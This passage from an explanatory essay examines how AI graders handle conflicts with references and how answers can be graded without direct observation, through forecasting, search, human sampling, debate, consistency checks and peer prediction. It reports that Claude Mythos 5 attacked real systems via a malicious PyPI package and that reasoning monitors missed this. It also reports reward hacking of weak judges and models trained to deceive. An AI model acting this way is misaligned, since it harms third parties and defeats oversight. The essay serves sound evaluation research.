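To test whether the conflict caused the errors, Lee and colleagues selected questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the grader's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, graders were about as accurate with the new reference as with the original. They could therefore follow a reference that the dataset counted as wrong if it matched their own answer, but a reference that contradicted their answer did not make them much less accurate. They may have been unsure of their answers to these questions, in which case the harm comes mainly from contradicting something a grader has learned well.

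Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell further when the replacement was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. It also fell further on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

### Is the limitation fundamental?

Lee and colleagues call the problem a "fundamental limitation" of language models as graders, partly because better instructions did not remove it. When they warned GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference, its drop on SciQ shrank from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the real enemy was Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect. Lee and colleagues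 read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

The results for some models trained to reason are hard to reconcile with the word "fundamental." GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of dataset and swap. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the reasoning model of the same size and family lost 13.8. Qwen-3-4B-think, also a reasoning model, lost 40.0 points, only slightly fewer than the 44.3 its ordinary version lost. Most of the graders tested had a serious weakness, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, largely avoided it. Developers who use small, cheap graders may still encounter it.

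Ordinary benchmarks also produce fewer conflicts, because most of their reference answers are right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that a manual check of 30 verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which could be read as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. The answer was that the two characters have no names. Gemini accepted this answer, even though it did not match the reference, because it was right on a more obvious reading of the question.

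### Matching a reference and judging truth

Gemini's verdict was wrong if its task was to decide whether the answer matched the reference, but reasonable if its task was to decide whether the answer was true. Likewise, GPT-4o failed at matching when it rejected Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, but a grader judging truth should reject that answer.

Matching an answer to a reference requires a grader to recognise when two wordings mean the same thing and to know how close the answer must be to count as correct. Prior knowledge helps the grader recognise a nickname, for instance, but the grader should not use it to dispute the reference. Judging truth requires evidence about the world. The reference is then one piece of evidence, and the grader also has to consider its source and date. Niwa and colleagues, for example, exclude two fact-checking sites from the evidence to make it less likely that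 a system will copy a published verdict.

Instructions to graders often fail to separate the two tasks. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses one prompt in which the grader checks whether search results support an answer and uses its "best judgment" if they are inconclusive. In a second prompt, the grader checks whether the answer matches any reference answer in meaning. Under both prompts, the grader decides whether the answer is "correct".

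Matching an answer to a reference is also a poor way to judge truth when many answers are acceptable. On HaluEval's single-answer questions, Kumar and colleagues found that a grader with only the reference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 when it had the background information instead. But on news summaries, a grader with only a human-written summary scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it reached with neither the summary nor the article.

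### When to override a reference

A grader that judges truth sometimes has to decide whether to trust the reference or its own answer. Suppose the grader is right with probability *g* on questions of this kind, the reference is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the grader is more likely to be right than the reference if

*g* × (1 − *r*) > *r* × (1 − *g*), which simplifies to *g* > *r*

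About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so a grader's own answer deserves more trust than the reference answer only if the grader is right more than about 97% of the time on the benchmark's questions. The required accuracy is lower for the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where an audit found that published research contradicted about 30% of the reference answers. But that benchmark's makers chose questions that leading models had failed, so a similar model would rarely reach even the lower accuracy.

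Evidence about the particular claim is a better reason to override a reference than a grader's general accuracy. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of how well models remember long conversations. A speaker named Melanie mentioned running a charity race "last Saturday". A model later answered that she ran it on the Saturday before 25 May 2023, but the reference answer was the Sunday. Two human annotators followed the reference and marked the answer wrong. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked it correct and pointed out that the reference did not fit the conversation. Gemini was right to override the reference because it had a record of what Melanie said, whereas GPT-4o had only its memory of *The Jungle Book*.

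Li and colleagues call this case representative of the disagreements they examined, but they do not report how many were like it. Overall, the grader agreed with each annotator less (scores of 0.80 and 0.82) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.90).

Even when a grader has good reason to doubt a reference answer, it should still report whether the response matches it, and flag the doubt separately. If graders substitute their own answers for references they doubt, two graders can score the same model against different answers, and a model that shares a grader's misconceptions gains points. Flagging the doubt lets a person check the reference and correct it for all graders.

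### News after the training cutoff

Chatbots face a similar conflict when users tell them about events after their training cutoff. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why it had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and suggested that sensational headlines had caused confusion, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

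The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Its training data would have contained no report of the capture whether or not it happened, so the lack of a report was not evidence that the capture hadn't happened. The model had reason to consider such a raid unlikely and could have answered that it was unable to confirm the event, but it had no basis for flatly denying it.

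ChatGPT could also have searched the web. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question two days later, and it searched and answered correctly. Their CJR article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in the decision not to search. Perplexity's spokesperson said that its system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to spend less computing on the answer. If such a system flags surprising questions as suspicious, it will be least likely to search when its prior knowledge is most out of date.

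Gemini 3 rejected a true claim even when it was shown evidence for it. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* describes a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in November 2025. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it rejected Karpathy's statement that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed signs of fakery. Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, the model found the same news and accepted the date.

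Trusting a search more than user-supplied documents is reasonable, since a user can forge a few articles but not the whole web. The supposed signs of forgery are harder to defend. The news was real, so the model seems to have started from the assumption that the documents were fake and then treated their details as proof.

Another user saw a similar pattern when asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* quotes a summary of the model's reasoning, which treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. The model also treated GPT-5's existence as doubtful. A grader that did this could still check whether an answer matched a document, but it would not use the document as evidence about the world.

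### The simulation that was real

In some cybersecurity tests, the mistaken belief came from the instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. In the tests, the models had to find hidden text on a target machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

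In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When PyPI's bot protection looked real, the model noted this and considered that an upload might be a real attack, but in its next step it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It later treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted parts of the exercise.

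Anthropic then showed each output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps, called it part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. The comparison is uneven because only the copies had to answer directly, but the 72% is hard to explain unless the earlier context had biased the model's reading.

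The model's beliefs do not fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic reran part of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real. At one point, the share of runs in which the model said the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. An explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

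In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. Automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event made a similar mistake in Anthropic's tests. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

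### Believing too much

Those monitors show the danger of the opposite policy, in which an evaluator accepts whatever it reads. Evidence of real events can also be forged. After Maduro's capture, EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reported that some widely shared photographs carried a watermark from Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found illegible text and inaccurate flags in images of supposed celebrations and protests. An evaluator shown one of these pictures should have rejected it without concluding that the capture was invented.

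Training can make a model accept more of what it is shown. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make small models treat false statements in their instructions as true. Before training, when the false statements came in documents, Qwen3-8B used them without attributing them to the document about 40% of the time. After training, it did so at least 69% of the time in every format tested. Lee and colleagues suggest training graders on cases where the reference conflicts with their own knowledge, so that they learn to follow the reference. This should make graders better at matching answers to the reference, but if they also became more accepting of documents in other tasks, a forged document could fool them more easily.

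Two tests published in August 2026 suggest that some AI products accept false claims more readily than others. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it published corrections.

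### Tests with recent events

Researchers can test how models handle unfamiliar claims by using events after the training cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used 800 generated false claims about eight such events. A model judged each claim and stated the basis for its verdict. Of the 240 claims in the final set, the model had reported no reliable basis for judging 108, general knowledge for 122, and recall of a specific fact for only one. It used general knowledge, for instance, to reject the idea that the World Economic Forum implants microchips.

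Relying on general knowledge works well for absurd falsehoods, but it could lead a model to reject a surprising truth, such as Maduro's capture. The final set contained only 40 true claims, so a model that called everything false would be right 86% of the time. A model's explanation of what it based its judgment on may also be wrong.

A recently published claim may not be new to a model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks from the last three months of 2025 and found that models could often verify the claims from older knowledge, because they concerned historical events or established policies. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) avoids much of this problem by basing its questions on recent news events, but it is designed to measure how well models search. To tell whether a model responds to good evidence or believes any document it is given, a test would also need true and false reports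 of equally surprising events, with some of the supporting documents forged.

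## What can replace direct observation when answers must be graded?

Developers who need to grade thousands of answers can rarely check each one against the facts. A computer can check a formal proof, but most claims are about the world, and every substitute for observing the world weakens the connection between grades and the facts. Waiting for an event to happen keeps the strongest connection, because somebody eventually sees the outcome. Searching for records keeps a weaker one, and comparing models' answers with one another keeps almost none.

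### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody has a reference answer to a question about the future, so a model can't have memorised one. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that the first train next New Year's Day will be late. The testers decide in advance how many minutes count as late and which record will settle the question. On the day, somebody checks that record and scores the forecast.

A common measure is the Brier score:

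Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the train is late and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is on time. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

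*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

A bad forecast can still score better on a single question. Suppose the chance of a delay is 70% and a second model says 95%. Seven times in ten the train is late, and the second model scores 0.0025 and beats the accurate one. Over many such questions, the second model would average about 0.27 and the accurate one 0.21, so exposing overconfidence takes many outcomes. Mistakes in the log also go unnoticed, because forecasts are graded against the log.

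Waiting to see whether an answer is right is too slow for most training, since a model may need feedback on thousands of answers a day. Waiting also can't settle questions about the goods train of 1931, which has already passed and left no record.

### Searching for records

Graders do much better with the right document, as Kumar and colleagues found, but someone or something has to find it first. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 15 models could do this, using more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had assessed between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, a model chose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "true" to "pants on fire", or answered "not enough information".

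Standard models answering from memory alone had a macro-F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Some may have lost points by abstaining, since PolitiFact has no label for an abstention. Of the models that reason before answering, those that improved gained only 0.06 on average, and one did slightly worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page.

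Models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles from a curated database. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with the nine summaries closest to each claim. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can match good evidence to the right label and mainly lack access to that evidence. The experiment is weak support for the claim that models can match evidence to labels, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The nine summaries included the one for the article about the claim 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. Copying was also possible with web search, where the two GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in about 45% of their answers.

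The study shows that models can often find an existing fact-check, which is useful because people keep repeating old falsehoods. It is weaker evidence about new claims, which DeVerna and colleagues did not test separately. A false claim still passes if PolitiFact got it wrong, or if nobody has checked it and several websites repeat it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better, but better search won't help when no record exists.

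### Checking a sample by hand

People can check a few answers carefully and leave the rest to a grader. The human labels are needed because a grader's mistakes can reverse a ranking of models as well as blur it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a case where this happens. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it marks is right wherever the grader is right. A better model then loses more points, because it correctly answers more of the questions the grader gets wrong, and the best model comes last.

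Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-checked sample to correct for such mistakes. It estimates a model's accuracy as

share of all answers the grader accepts + (share of the sample people accept − share of the sample the grader accepts)

Suppose a grader marks 10,000 answers and accepts 80% of them. People check a random sample of 200 further answers from the same model. The grader accepts 80% of this sample and people accept 70%, so the grader's rate is 10 points too high. The estimated share of acceptable answers is therefore 80% + (70% − 80%) = 70%.

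People's verdicts on the sample would have given an estimate of 70% even without the grader. The grader helps when the sample is unusual. If the 200 answers had been easier than average, people might have accepted 74% of them and the grader 84%. The estimate from people's verdicts alone would then be 74%, while the corrected estimate would still be 70%.

How much the grader helps depends on how often it disagrees with people about individual answers. The table compares two graders that each accept 160 of the 200 answers, while people accept 140.

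| | Careful grader | Erratic grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 20 | 40 |
| **Right answers rejected** | 0 | 20 |
| **Estimated accuracy** | 70% | 70% |
| **95% margin of error** | ±4.2 points | ±7.5 points |

The 200 human verdicts alone have a margin of 6.4 points, so the careful grader makes the estimate more precise and the erratic one makes it less precise. A later version of the method avoids this loss of precision by giving a poor grader less weight. With the best weight, the erratic grader reduces the margin to 6.2 points.

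Dorner and colleagues calculated the most human labels that any such method could save. However many answers the grader marks, *n* human labels can be worth at most *n* / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. They proved that if at least half of the grader's verdicts are right, but no larger a share than of the model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The grader can then at most double the value of the labels, so a developer who would have needed 400 still needs at least 200.

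For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the grader also makes 100 mistakes. The grader is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers, in which case all 100 of its mistakes are rejections of right answers. Only half of its 200 rejections are then correct, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the grader can make 200 human labels as informative as 360 at most.

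The limit matters most for new models, which are often better than any available grader. It doesn't apply when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or when a strong grader marks a weak model. In tests on MT-Bench and the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where graders gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting graders give probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two for models as good as the grader.

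Most versions of the method also require testers to choose the sample without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement for rankings, so earlier votes can determine which two models people compare next.

The correction adjusts the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. In the example, the grader accepted 8,000 answers although only about 7,000 were right, so at least 1,000 wrong answers passed and nobody knows which. The accuracy of the 200 labels also depends on the observations behind them. If wrong answers fool the people checking the sample, as many did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the corrected average will be distorted too.

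### Debate

An evaluator who can't see the evidence can judge a debate between two models that have seen it. The models argue for opposite answers, and the judge, who is less capable or less informed than they are, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the debate but not the story. A program checked whether each quotation in the debate appeared word for word in the story and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations.

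After a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, people were right 78% of the time and models 54%. Making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making single advisers more persuasive reduced it, because nobody challenged them when they were wrong.

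The verified quotations gave the judge actual text from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. A wrong answer can still win with real quotations if the other debater misses the passage that refutes it. When human judges made mistakes, it was usually because the case for the right answer was weak, often with badly chosen quotations.

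Much of the benefit may have come from the evidence debaters passed on, more than from their arguing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks with model judges. When debaters had a text that the judge lacked, the judge did better with debate than without the text, but no better than when given the text directly. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and logic problems, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

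Later experiments tested judges who already held opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had two copies of GPT-4o debate claims about the disease, citing sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no set text to quote from. About half of the human judges in that study started with a false belief about the topic.

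| Study | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Khan and colleagues**, verified quotations | People | 60% | 88% |
| | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| **Rahman and colleagues**, cited sources | People | 63% | 70% |
| **Carro and colleagues**, no set text | People | 41% | 58% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The studies used different questions and judges, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of quotations. In the last study, people improved a good deal but ended only 8 points above random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, but Gemma's was too large for that. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised human accuracy to 65%.

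Debate also made people's confidence more realistic in the COVID-19 study, though not by enough to rely on. Judges' confidence in their answers had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Saying "50%" every time would score 0.25, so their confidence was only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a single adviser.

A critic's ability seems to affect how much it helps a model judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another agree or disagree with the solution. The judge could see the whole problem. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the model that solved the problem, and made no difference in the other two.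 The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising right solutions and the judge checked what it said instead of summarising it. Further rounds of argument did not help. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model can learn to exploit its grader. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge. Without a critic, the judge came to accept more solutions even as fewer were right. Adding a critic to raise objections kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers. They had to limit critiques to 150 words because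 the judge favoured length. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time.

Mathematics suits debate because a judge can check an objection by redoing the disputed step. If two models debated whether the railway engineer kept bees, with no document about his home life, they could only give reasons why it was likely or unlikely, and the judge would choose the more plausible answer.

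### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator with no evidence can still check whether a model's answers agree with one another. If a model gives 1902 as the year a viaduct opened and later gives 1904, at least one answer is false. The check doesn't reveal which answer is false, or whether both are.

Contradictory probabilities also prove an error. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that tomorrow's train will be late and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't be. These add up to 120%, when they should add up to 100%. The table compares this pair with a consistent one, 60% and 40%, by adding the Brier scores of the two forecasts in each pair.

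| Forecasts | Total score if the train is late | Total score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **70% late, 50% not late** | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| **60% late, 40% not late** | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The consistent pair scores better whatever happens, so the first pair is faulty even before the train arrives. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied similar tests to GPT-4's forecasts and found inconsistencies between forecasts for an event and its opposite, between forecasts for two wordings of the same question, and within series of forecasts that should have moved in only one direction.

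Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. A model that gives probabilities of 70% and 30% is consistent even if trains on that line are late only one day in ten. A false story can be consistent too, like Russell's about Bishop Stubbs. A model that has learned a myth well will repeat it however someone phrases the question. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites earlier research on TruthfulQA that found little or no correlation between answering reworded questions consistently and answering them correctly.

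### Counting votes

Agreement between different models would be stronger evidence if their mistakes were independent, like those of Earman's witnesses. But language models learn from much the same text, so they can make the same mistakes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

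A panel of graders has the same weakness. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine model graders, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Adding more graders with the same correlation would never bring the total above 2.6 votes.

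Using better models doesn't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Choosing models from different companies may not be enough either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that the same confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would explain. Disagreement within a panel is still useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong and which answers a person should check.

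### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a model when its answer helps predict other models' answers. It began as a way to encourage people to answer honestly when nobody could check their answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models, using a separate and possibly much weaker model to make the predictions.

1. Several models answer the same question.
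2. The predictor estimates how likely one model, the target, was to give the answer it gave.
3. The predictor reads another model's answer, the source, and estimates the same probability again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. Its final score combines the results for every target.

Suppose the target says that the viaduct opened in 1904. If the predictor gives this answer a probability of 30% at first and 80% after reading the source's answer, the source earns ln 0.8 − ln 0.3 = 0.98 points. The source would lose points if its answer made the target's answer harder to predict.

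The source does not have to agree with the target, because a well-informed answer can help to predict a wrong one. For example, someone who understands a difficult problem can often guess which mistake a weaker student will make. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher expected reward. If their priors differ, honesty is still close to an equilibrium when the pool of models and predictors is large and varied.

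Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Retraining it on direct verdicts from a grader with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In a separate test, direct graders were worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

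The proof covers a model that lies on its own, but not several that collude. It also concerns honesty rather than accuracy, so a model can score well by sincerely reporting a false belief. Suppose the viaduct opened in 1902, but every model's training text gave 1904. One model finds the original log and answers "1902". If that answer lowers the predictor's probability that another model will answer "1904" from 30% to 10%, the model that found the log loses 1.10 points, while a model that repeats the shared mistake still earns 0.98.
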